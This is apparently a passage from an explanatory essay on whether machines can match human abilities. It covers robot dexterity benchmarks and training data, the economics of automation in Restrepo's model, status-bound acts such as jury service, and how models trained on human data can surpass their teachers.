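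Collins, Robert Evans and two colleagues published results from these games in 2006. Judges with normal colour vision couldn't reliably pick out colour-blind people who were pretending to see colours. But judges with perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, usually caught people who were pretending to have it. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about red and green, while few people grow up around talk of perfect pitch. In later games, blind people were likewise better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind.

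Collins then played the game himself. He had spent about thirty years among gravitational wave physicists, and he and one of them each answered seven questions about the field. Of nine researchers who compared the answers, seven couldn't decide who was the physicist and two chose Collins. The test was small and included no mathematics, and Collins couldn't have designed a detector, but he had learned to talk like a physicist without doing any physics.

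The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a more extreme case, Madeleine, who was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy, and had never used her hands by the age of sixty. She had learned about the world from people who talked and read to her, and Sacks found her highly intelligent and articulate. Collins concluded that developing a language takes a community of people with bodies, but that an individual needs very little body to learn it. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had physical feelings and a body that other people could move around in the world.

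Both can find support in how Madeleine's story ended. She had learned a great deal from talk, but she learned to use her hands only when she began to reach for things herself, and she later became a sculptor.

Language models have no physical feelings, but they do well at Collins's game. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version in which a judge talked for five minutes with a person and a program. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a particular persona. This result suggests that a machine can acquire much interactional expertise from text alone, although five minutes with an ordinary judge is an easier test than an expert's questions.

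In one test, language models given a simulated body navigated well but handled objects poorly. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model got five practice runs per task and then faced unfamiliar rooms. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that all nine got full marks for finding their way through a warehouse, and that the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts across the ten tasks. But none of them put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed only five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing its fingers around it.

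Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment that makes such failures harder to interpret. The company Robocurve asked an Astra model to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. The model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With new control software that let it change speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10, with a median of 4 minutes. So part of the original difficulty came from the software connecting the model to the arms.

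### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now called *Moravec's paradox*. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been under pressure to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain does both well and without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, which may be why people find it hard and notice how they do it.

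Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox mostly to a shortage of data. People post very little online about how to move an arm while washing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. Language models learned from what people wrote, so they missed this knowledge. The company believes robots will overcome the shortage as they gather experience.

The two explanations are compatible, and neither implies a principled limit. The paradox is also less general than it sounds. Some tasks, such as adding 2 and 3, are easy for both people and machines, but people rarely mention them.

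### What robots can do now

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. Another robot of the same model, Tiangong Ultra, won the final the next day in 8.64 seconds, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). The winner then crashed into a padded barrier, and staff carried almost all the runners away on stretchers. The fastest robot at the previous year's games took more than 20 seconds. In April 2026, a robot from the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record, according to AP's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026).

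Running is hard, but the track is predictable. The roboticist Brian Machado told Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". Engineers can therefore train a robot to run or dance in a simulation, where practice is fast and cheap. Jim Fan, who directs robotics at Nvidia, calls such a robot a "blind gymnast", Hindustan Times reports. It performs a practised routine well, but does less well when it meets something unexpected, such as a kerb or a small child.

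Most household tasks involve objects that move, bend or break. Physical Intelligence's robots completed 10 of Holson's 15 challenges by Understanding AI's count and 11 by Scientific American's. The counts probably differ because of the orange task, which needed a tool. The average success rate was 52%, but the robots got 72% of the way through a task on average, so many of the failures came after they had done part of the task. Physical Intelligence reported no speeds, but Understanding AI says that the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

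The robots learned each task from people who did it repeatedly by controlling them remotely. For the sock, the company used 176 successful examples. The robots had no sense of force. Holson had expected them to need one to use a key or spread peanut butter, but a camera near the fingers was enough, because the robot could see the knife bend and the bread give way. A machine can therefore match a human skill without the sense that people rely on for it.

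That is far from being able to do housework. Holson warned in Scientific American that the robot might fail if the table, sock or lighting changed, and that each step towards more varied conditions seems to take about ten times as much data. Rivière and Denain found the same weakness across the field, and their survey gives several examples of what robots could do by February 2026.

| Task | What robots had done | Stage |
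|---|---|---|
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Positioned one type of plank while a person did the screwing | Early research |
| Connecting cables inside a PC case | Plugged connectors into ports that were easy to reach | Significant limits in the lab |
| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Succeeded at 3 to 5 times human duration, but not with new kinds of lock or object | Significant limits in the lab |
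| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Worked for an hour with about 95% accuracy, at a quarter of a worker's speed | Validated in the lab |
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Worked in real warehouses, with reliability above 99% according to roboticists | In commercial use |

Rivière and Denain don't think speed is the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Longer hours make up for slowness only up to a point. A robot that takes three times as long as a person would do nearly seven hours of human work in a day, but one that takes ten times as long would do only two.

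Whether a robot's failure counts against parity with humans also depends on whether people can do the task. Robert Griffin, whose team was among the winners of a 2026 US Army competition for humanoid robots, said in Military Times' *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (2026) that no robot can run 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and operate for 24 hours. No person can do that either, so it isn't evidence against parity. Griffin's own robot missed when it tried to shovel dirt into a bucket, and it later collapsed. Most adults can shovel dirt into a bucket, so that failure is more relevant.

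### Holson's second list

Holson published 15 harder challenges in January 2026. A robot has to catch a thrown egg, separate the yolk from the white using the shell, drive a nail flush with the wood, and sort a hand of cards while keeping them hidden from an opponent. Holson allows the robot 46 minutes to put a cover on a duvet.

More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. Robots at the Beijing games in August still struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026). On the first list, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported in April that a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era had peeled oranges with its hands 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool. If that is right, by April one company's robot could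 peel an orange by hand, which no robot Holson knew of in January could do. But the speed comparison doesn't show how often the robot succeeded, or whether it could peel any orange it was given.

Experts disagree about how soon capable robots will arrive. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, argues in Hindustan Times that once robots can reliably perform individual dexterous actions, existing AI will be able to chain them into complex tasks. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. Holson has changed his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. Understanding AI concludes, after interviews with many roboticists, that the remaining problems will take many years and perhaps decades to solve. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor, told AP that true progress will mean humanoids that work autonomously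 for hours in warehouses and factories and generate real economic value.

Gajewski's argument depends heavily on the word "reliably". If each step of a chore succeeds 52% of the time, independently of the others, five steps in a row succeed about 4% of the time. Even at 99% a step, a chore of 50 steps fails about two times in five. A robot that notices a failed step can try again, which would raise the step's success rate from 52% to 77%, as long as the first attempt hasn't broken anything. So the ability to notice and recover from errors may matter as much as dexterity, and *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) proposes it as a better measure of progress than speed. Wai-keung Fung, the roboticist who wrote the article, says that no robot can yet reliably handle the whole laundry process.

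Robots also lag behind people in touch. The best robot hands can move as well as human hands, but Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, told Hindustan Times that they are less sensitive. People can easily find a single grain of sand by feel. No law of physics prevents a sensor from doing the same, so this is also a practical limit.

Somatic knowledge is also partly specific to one body. A fixed arm can reach across a table without falling over, but a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet. According to The Conversation, engineers therefore can't install one robot's skill on another like an app. Some knowledge does carry over, such as what a shirt looks like and where its shoulders are likely to be. The Open X-Embodiment project has pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot to find out how much carries over.

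### Acts that seem to require being human

Some acts seem to require being human, whatever the performer can do. A robot with better hands and more data still could not serve on a jury. A capability is different from a *status*, which is a standing that someone has because of their origins, their history or what others recognise them as. One test is to imagine another performer that does the same thing, with the same results, under the same conditions. If people would still say that it hadn't done the act, it lacks a status rather than a capability.

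Jury service is the clearest case of a role that requires a place in society as well as ability. A juror must be able to listen to evidence, weigh it and discuss it with others, but in a US federal court a juror must also be a US citizen and at least 18. A foreign judge is ineligible, however capable, while a 17-year-old citizen can become eligible on turning 18 without learning anything new. A robot that reached the same verdicts as human jurors, for equally good reasons, still wouldn't be a juror. Legislators could make it eligible by passing a law, without making it any more capable. There may still be good reasons why a capable robot shouldn't serve, since part of the purpose of a jury is for the accused to be judged by people who live under the same laws.

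Giving birth is mostly a capability, and nothing in physics prevents a machine from carrying a fetus to term and delivering a living baby. In 2017, researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in fluid-filled bags that served as artificial wombs. Nobody has grown a human baby from embryo to birth outside a body, but this limit is practical, and many countries also restrict the research. Whether the machine would be the child's mother is a separate question that depends on genes, law and who raises the child.

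Comforting a grieving friend is harder to divide up. If success means that the friend feels understood, a machine can be good at it. In a 2024 study by Yidan Yin and two colleagues, AI-written messages made people feel more heard than messages from other people did. But people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from an AI. The words were the same, so the drop came from what readers believed about the writer.

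Who or what someone is can affect how well they perform a task. If the task is to comfort a person who knows who is comforting them, a machine may do worse however good its words are, because that person wants to hear from someone who will also die one day, or who has also buried a parent. A machine could hide what it is, but then it would be succeeding at a different task, since the person would no longer know who was comforting them. A robot can wear out, but it can't truthfully say that it lost its mother at twelve. Most people can't say that either, and nobody concludes that they lack an ability. How much it matters that the comforter is a machine could also change, since it depends on the attitudes of the people who need comfort.

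The parity claim is worth arguing about only if it covers capabilities and leaves out statuses, such as being a citizen, a mother or a fellow mourner, except for their measurable effects on other people. If statuses counted, the claim would fail, but by the same standard no human could do everything another human does, since nobody else can be the person who taught you to swim. None of the evidence from bodies, skills or societies refutes the claim about capabilities. But that claim leaves out some of what people care about most, because a grieving friend may want a particular person and not just the best possible comfort.

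## Why some possible machines are not built

Every machine capability costs money, and a priority limit remains when people would rather spend that money on something else. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models this choice across an economy.

### Feasible and worthwhile

In Restrepo's model, people and computers can both contribute to each kind of work, ω. If people work L(ω) hours and computers use Q(ω) units of compute, together they complete

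X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

units of work. The cost α(ω) is the amount of compute that replaces one hour of human work. If it is 20 units, then 100 units of compute accomplish as much as five hours of human work. For physical work, Restrepo counts the energy that machines use as well.

If α(ω) is infinite, no amount of compute can replace the person. If it is finite, automation is feasible, but people may keep the work because the economy's compute is limited and worth more elsewhere.

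Suppose that a unit of compute would earn $10 in its best alternative use. The other numbers in this example are also invented.

| Task | Compute to replace an hour of work | Cost of that compute | Hourly wage | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.5 units | $5 | $25 | Computers |
| Welcoming hotel guests | 8 units | $80 | $25 | People, because they are cheaper |
| Repairing antique clocks | Infinite | No amount is enough | $40 | People, because no machine can |

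The hotel would switch to machines if the price of compute fell below about $3.13 a unit, or if it had to pay its staff more than $80 an hour. If an inventor worked out how a machine could repair clocks using 6 units of compute an hour, the machine would cost $60 an hour to run. People would therefore go on repairing clocks for $40 an hour, and customers would notice no difference. But the limit on machine clock repair would have changed from a practical limit to a priority limit.

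An infinite cost in the model can reflect either a principled limit or a practical one. Restrepo allows an infinite cost to become finite when somebody finds a method.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work keeps increasing or each additional unit becomes ever more valuable. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can grow without limit while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value stays bounded. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and design as examples, though he says the boundary between the two categories will depend on what people want in future.

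Suppose that output is √(xy), where x is energy production and y is food production. When both are 1, increasing y adds output at a rate of 0.5 per unit. If x grows to 10,000 and y stays at 1, that rate rises to 50. As x keeps growing, automating food production eventually becomes worth any finite cost. But if output is x + y, another unit of y adds 1 however large x becomes. In that case, people may keep producing food forever if machines need much more compute for it than for energy.

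Restrepo proves that, on his assumptions, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. People can still do bottleneck work alongside machines and earn wages for it, because their work saves compute. But a wage can't exceed the value of the compute that would replace the worker, so wages stop rising with output. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and Restrepo cites an estimate that this could reach 10⁵⁴. At that point, 8 billion people would add less than a billionth of a billionth of the total, even if each were worth 10¹⁸ operations a second, the top of his range for a brain. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the world he describes, output would barely change.

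He also considers what delays automation. If compute is scarce, priority limits cause the delay, so machines take over a task some time after it becomes feasible, and wages adjust gradually. If compute is plentiful, practical limits cause the delay, so machines take over a task as soon as somebody finds a method, and wages can drop suddenly.

None of this is evidence for the parity claim. Restrepo assumes that every task eventually has a finite cost, and he uses this assumption as his definition of AGI. If some human task always had an infinite cost, the assumption would be false, and if that task were a bottleneck, automation could not remove it.

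Restrepo offers some support for the premise in the case of social work, which people often think requires a human. He imagines an AI system that performs as well as the best therapists in the world, knows its patient perfectly, never tires, and is available at any hour. He doubts that anyone would insist on a human instead. On this view, a machine can make up for its lack of a "human touch" with more compute, so the task requires a large but finite amount of it.

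### Objections to the model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that some work can't be replaced in this way. Sports fans care about human struggle and achievement, so it is hard to see how any amount of compute could substitute for an athlete. Robots have already run 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt, but even a faster robot wouldn't be a human champion. Thompson and colleagues don't think this is a serious problem for the model, because output can grow without limit if machines can do a large enough set of tasks, even if they can't do all of them.

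Thompson and colleagues have more serious doubts about Restrepo's formula for output. It assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all the labour and compute doubles the output. They point out that a shortage of rare earth minerals or other materials might limit growth whatever machines can do. People also buy more healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer, and some want satisfying work for its own sake. If enough people want such work, automating everything would leave them worse off in that respect.

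Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn more than they did in a world with no automation. Thompson and colleagues answer that the relevant comparison is with today's economy, which is already partly automated, and that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

The objection most relevant to what gets built is to Restrepo's other premise, that compute will keep growing without bound. Physics sets some limit eventually, but Restrepo needs only enough compute for his results to hold approximately. Thompson and colleagues doubt that growth will get that far on its own. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Chips that do many calculations in parallel have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved language models as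 much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Most of the progress came from spending more money on hardware.

If efficiency stops improving, twice the compute will cost twice as much, and at some point nobody will want to buy more. Some tasks could then have a finite cost that nobody ever pays. Thompson and colleagues add that some tasks may need many times more compute than others before machines overtake people. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI system scored 16% in 2025 and the average person 62%. That score is now out of date, so the example no longer supports their point, though the point may still hold for other tasks.

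### The cost of learning a task once

Restrepo's formula includes the cost of the compute a machine uses each time it does some work, but not the cost of training the machine. It can therefore explain why people don't use a machine that can already do a job, but not why nobody trained one. In practice, the cost of training often decides whether a machine is built.

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and four colleagues, including Thompson, examined whether American firms would save money by using computer vision, the technology that lets computers interpret images, for tasks it could already do. They found that automation would save money on tasks that accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for such work.

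One example from the study is a small bakery. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients are fit to use, which a camera and a trained model could do. With five bakers each earning $48,000 a year, this checking costs the bakery about $14,400 a year, far less than the price of a custom vision system. The bakery may also struggle to realize the saving, because the checks add up to only about a third of one baker's job and it still needs five people at the ovens. Thompson and colleagues cite the study's conclusion that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

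Svanberg and colleagues based the 23% figure on the technology of the time, assuming that a firm would have to adapt a model to its task with its own labelled pictures. General-purpose models now accept a photograph and a question in ordinary language, so a baker could ask one about a bag of flour without training anything. That removes much of the initial cost for easy cases. The bakery would still have to install a camera, connect the answers to its work and deal with mistakes. A task that needs very high accuracy may still require a specially trained system.

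Factories were automated first partly because they repeat the same tasks often. Market Business News reports that five million industrial robots were working in 2025. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a humanoid robot from the company Figure moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. BMW had to add safety barriers and improve its wireless network for the trial. Those costs are small when spread over 90,000 parts, but a household with one bed to make could not justify them.

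### What copying changes

People also never learn most of what they could. Lewis could have learned Finnish, and most adults could learn to tune a piano or sew up a wound, but few people learn all three. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about 350,000 waking hours in 60 years. If mastering a difficult skill takes 10,000 hours, a person who did nothing but learn could master at most 35 such skills and would have no time to use any. A 60-year-old may have the ability to train as a surgeon but would have few years left to work as one.

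The skill also has to be learned again by each person. A country that needs 1,000 surgeons has to train 1,000 people, and a surgeon's retirement takes the skill out of use. Once a machine has learned a task, its owner can copy the settings of its model to other machines almost for nothing. If training costs F, running one copy for a year costs c, and n copies are in use, the cost per copy in the first year is

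F/n + c

For people, the training cost doesn't shrink in this way, because each of them has to be trained separately.

Suppose a vision system for checking ingredients costs $1 million to develop and $2,000 to install in each bakery. One bakery that saves $14,400 a year would need about 70 years to recover the cost. A company that sold the system to 1,000 such bakeries would spend $3 million in total, and the bakeries would together save that much in less than three months. Svanberg and colleagues likewise expected automation to spread faster if specialist suppliers served many firms.

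A person deciding whether to learn a skill has to consider how much they will use it themselves, but a developer can copy a trained skill to many machines and so add up demand from everyone. Training a robot to peel oranges ten times a year for one fair would never pay for itself, but it might if thousands of cafés wanted the same skill. Copying therefore makes it more worthwhile to develop skills that many people need now and then, but makes little difference for skills that matter in only one place.

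Copying doesn't remove every cost. Each copy uses compute, so the running cost in Restrepo's model remains. A robot's skill also needs a suitable body, and each body costs money to build. The robotics company 1X advertises its home robot NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month, according to Market Business News. At an assumed $30 an hour for a human cleaner, the subscription would have to replace about 17 hours of cleaning a month to pay for itself. Owners can also schedule a remote expert to supervise NEO through difficult tasks, and copying doesn't remove the cost of that person's time.

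A developer may also hesitate to pay for a skill that competitors can copy. One response is to keep the training data private, and robotics companies have a strong reason to do so because their data are expensive.

### Robot data

Developers of language models got most of their text without paying the people who wrote it, but robot developers have no comparable free supply of demonstrations. The largest open set that Understanding AI found, ABC-130K, has about 3,500 hours of demonstrations, less than two years of one person's full-time work. Its creators describe it in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) as 134,806 recordings of 195 tasks on an inexpensive two-armed robot. Developers can get more by pooling collections. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) lists nine open sets with more than 11,000 hours in total, though some of the data comes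 from simulated robots.

The roboticist Ken Goldberg describes a "100,000-year data gap", the time a person would need to read all the text used to train large language models. He notes that eight hours of paid work produce only eight hours of robot data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). Reading time is a loose guide to how much data a robot needs, and nobody knows how much would be enough. Without counting the robots, 100,000 years of round-the-clock recording at an assumed wage of $20 an hour would cost about $17.5 billion, which a large technology company could afford.

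The shortage of robot data is partly a priority limit and partly a practical one. It would be only a priority limit if money were the sole obstacle, but nobody knows whether buying more of the same recordings would produce a robot that can do housework, and new techniques could greatly reduce the amount needed.

Simulation avoids the expense for walking and dancing, but Understanding AI explains why it works less well for handling objects. A virtual robot that moves at random may never hit a nail with a hammer, and so never get a reward to learn from. In 2017 researchers got one to learn hammering in about 50 hours by rewarding it for each stage, such as picking up the hammer. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned a better technique in about six hours. Simulators also model friction, cloth and food imperfectly, so a movement that works in simulation may fail on a real robot.

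Robots that did useful work would collect data at no additional cost, but a robot needs a lot of data before anyone will pay for its work. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem". Companies have to pay for the early data themselves, and the cheapest kind to collect is video of people.

### Learning from videos of people

A human hand differs from a gripper, so a robot can't simply replay a person's movements. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested how much a robot can still learn from those movements. They used a model from Physical Intelligence, where several of them work, that takes in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produces movements. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while they did four tasks, and software worked out how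 their hands moved. The researchers then trained the model on an equal mix of these videos and robot recordings of similar tasks.

Each test included something that appeared only in the human videos, such as an unfamiliar kitchen or a rule for sorting eggs by colour. The videos for all four tasks totalled just 14 hours.

| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
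| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table with new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The scores for the spice rack and dresser are the share of attempts that succeeded, while the scores for the eggs are the share of eggs sorted correctly.

Kareer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with models that had seen less variety in their earlier robot training. Models with none of that training, or only a quarter of the variety, got no benefit from the human videos. The benefit appeared as the variety increased and was largest for a model that had also learned from many other types of robot. So the cheap human video helped only models that had already been trained on varied robot data, which somebody had to pay for. The researchers also couldn't reliably tell from the video how far a hand was open, so the model had to learn when to close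 its gripper from robot recordings alone.

Figure has invested much more heavily in human video. Its *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to film themselves doing chores and other work. The company says it first tried to buy such data, but no supplier could provide enough of the right variety and quality. In its first four months, the app paid contributors $15 million, and it was taking in 30 minutes of video every second. That is about 43,000 hours a day, roughly 12 times the size of ABC-130K. However, human video isn't a direct substitute for robot recordings, and Figure discards clips that are poor, fraudulent or too similar to others.

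On 17 September 2026 Figure published a test of Helix 2.5, a model trained on this material. Its humanoid robots had to tidy away toys, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes around San Francisco where the company had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the robot had to pick up all of the 13 to 15 toys, with at most a minute for each, and that the corners of a folded towel had to lie within about an inch of one another. Partial success counted as failure, as did any trial in which a person had to step in for safety.

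The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A model with the same design and training for the three tasks, but without the human videos, completed 9%. Леви's *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* gives 8.3% for this second model. All these results come from Figure, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent reviewers have checked them.

The test was stricter than most robot demonstrations, because the company fixed the scoring rules in advance and used the same version of the model in every home. But the robots had already practised all three tasks elsewhere, and only the homes and objects were unfamiliar. The 9% model was also easy to beat, because it began with random settings, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, had started from a model already trained on images and text. The comparison therefore suggests that human video is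 much better than no earlier training, but not that it is better than other kinds of earlier training.

A comparison with Helix 02 is more informative, though less controlled. According to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in the unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single site where Figure had collected data, and did so with half as much task data. If that holds up, human video has begun to reduce the costly robot data needed for each new home.

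Figure's result also seems to conflict with the finding that human video helps only after varied robot training, since Helix 2.5 began with human video. The amount of video may explain the difference. Kareer and colleagues added 14 hours at the end of training, while Figure started with a very large collection and taught the robot its tasks afterwards.

### How much money goes to robots

Venture capital firms put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robot companies in the first eleven months of 2026, more than twice the record set in all of 2025, Lichtenberg reports. Figure says that it alone will spend over $1 billion on data and compute within a year. The venture funding is still only about a sixtieth of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned in capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres, as Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results.

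The two figures aren't directly comparable, because venture capital leaves out what large companies spend on their own robots, and data centres can train robot models as well as chatbots. Still, that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Language models already earn a lot of money and home robots earn very little, so investors have good reasons to put more into data centres.

The present gap between chatbots and robots is weak evidence about what machines could do, because developers have put far more money into chatbots and began with trillions of words of existing text. Robots might not catch up even if investors reversed the amounts, since ten times the money might buy ten times as much video without giving robots a sense of touch.

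### Languages that few companies served

People speak about 7,000 languages, but for years commercial speech recognition systems covered only a hundred or so, because few companies expected to earn back the cost of recording and transcribing the others. Coverage expanded once someone paid for that work.

In 2023 Meta built speech recognition for more than 1,100 languages using recordings of the New Testament that religious organisations had already made. Many other languages had no such recordings, so Meta worked with local organisations to recruit and pay native speakers to make new ones. In November 2025 it released Omnilingual ASR, a free system that transcribes more than 1,600 languages. Meta said that about 500 of them had never been transcribed by AI.

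Methods had improved too. The system first learned from a huge amount of untranscribed speech, so it needed fewer transcribed hours in each language. But versions of that technique had existed for several years, and it still required recordings in each language. For many of these languages, the remaining obstacle was paying people to record and transcribe speech.

Meta reported that the system got fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78% of the 1,600 languages. At an error rate of one in ten, a sentence of 60 characters would still contain about six errors, and the other 22% of languages did worse. For a language outside the 1,600, a speaker can give the system a few recordings with transcripts and get a rough speech recogniser without further training. It is less accurate than a fully trained one, but a village school could now try it in an afternoon for a language that no company would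 have funded.

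## Learning from humans and going beyond them

Developers choose which skills to try to teach a machine for financial reasons, but the claim that human ability is a ceiling is about how much a machine could learn from any amount of teaching. It seems that a machine that learns by copying people can at best become as good as they are.

### The imitation argument

During training, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its score depends on how much probability it gave to the word that a person actually wrote. A model can learn chess from written records of games in the same way. Suppose that in one position 70% of the recorded players took a pawn and 30% moved a knight. The model's average penalty is

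−(0.7 × log q + 0.3 × log(1 − q))

where q is the probability it gives to taking the pawn. The penalty is lowest when q is 0.7. If moving the knight wins and taking the pawn loses, a model that always predicted the knight move would get a worse score. Training rewards the model for matching people, including their mistakes.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this argument. Suppose that several players supplied the records, and that each was equally likely to supply the move in any position. A model that fits the records perfectly then plays as if it picked one of those players at random for every move. If three players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model finds it 60% of the time. Because the model's success rate is an average of the players' rates, it can't be higher than the best player's.

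This is the best case for the ceiling claim, and the proof is correct. But it applies only to systems that learn from human output alone and act by drawing at random from the probabilities they have learned. Developers can change both conditions. Matching a person also sometimes takes more ability than the person has, contrary to what the argument suggests.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

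*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. One line might read "8,633, 89, 97". The writer picked 89 and 97 and did one multiplication. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first, so it has to factor the number to predict what comes next. The obvious way is to divide by each prime in turn, which takes 24 divisions to reach 89. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows how to factor the product in a practical amount of time on existing computers.

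Yudkowsky argues that a language model's score would keep improving if its ability rose past that of the person who wrote the text, though he doesn't expect models to factor very large numbers. Scientific papers are a more common example. A model that predicts a results section has to work out how the experiment would go, while the writer only had to record what happened in the laboratory.

Some commenters on the essay accepted this conclusion but disputed part of the reasoning. Yudkowsky had written that the models' training task is harder than "being an actual human". One commenter replied that the tasks people face also leave room for performance beyond human ability, since a more intelligent person would do better at them. Another pointed out that we can't infer what score a particular system could reach from the best possible score on a task.

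This last objection limits what the factoring example can show. Rewarding a model for doing better than people doesn't give it a way to do so. Lists of products and primes are also a tiny share of the text on the internet, so a model gains very little by learning to factor. Even a model that could do better than the writer of a text may not show it, because a good predictor continuing a weak student's essay will add the mistakes the student would have made.

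Language models have surpassed people at the task they are trained on, predicting the next word. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did this worse than even fairly small models on ordinary web text. So training on human text doesn't limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote it, though a given model may not exceed that ability at more useful tasks.

### Combining many teachers

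A setting called *temperature* controls how a model turns its probabilities into choices. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives a move a 70% probability plays it 70% of the time. Near 0, the model almost always plays the most probable move, so it follows something like a majority vote of its teachers.

Suppose that 101 players each choose the better of two moves 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent, so one player's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that at least 51 of them are right is

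Σ C(101, i) × 0.6^i × 0.4^(101 − i) ≈ 0.98

where i runs from 51 to 101 and C(101, i) is the number of ways to pick i players out of 101. A model that copies a random player is right 60% of the time. A model that always makes the most popular move is right about 98% of the time, even though it learned from the same records.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with chess games from the website Lichess. Their models saw only the written moves and results, not the rules. One model learned from players with ratings of up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. At a temperature near 0, the first two reached a rating of about 1,500, higher than anyone whose games they had learned from. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass those players.

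Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players mostly make reasonable moves and occasionally blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes most of the blunders.

The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think these players were too similar to one another. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety when the records included stronger players.

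Voting doesn't correct mistakes that everyone shares. Suppose all 101 judges have the same misconception about 30% of the questions, and each is independently right six times out of seven on the rest. Each judge is still right 60% of the time, because 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6. But the majority is right only about 70% of the time, and adding a million more judges with the same misconception wouldn't raise that figure. Voting can also make accuracy worse. If each judge is right only 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

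*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined this with invented facts about fictional people and places. In one test, 100 simulated experts each knew only 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Most of the experts were wrong about any given fact, but they gave different wrong answers, so the right answer was still the most common one.

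Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can do better than each of its sources. If lawyers write most of the text about law, a model that learns from it can pick up the lawyers' knowledge even if most people are wrong about the law. A model can also combine facts known to different sources. One person may know that Ana was born in a certain town, and another may know which country the town is in. A model that learned both facts could work out the country of Ana's birth, which neither person could do alone.

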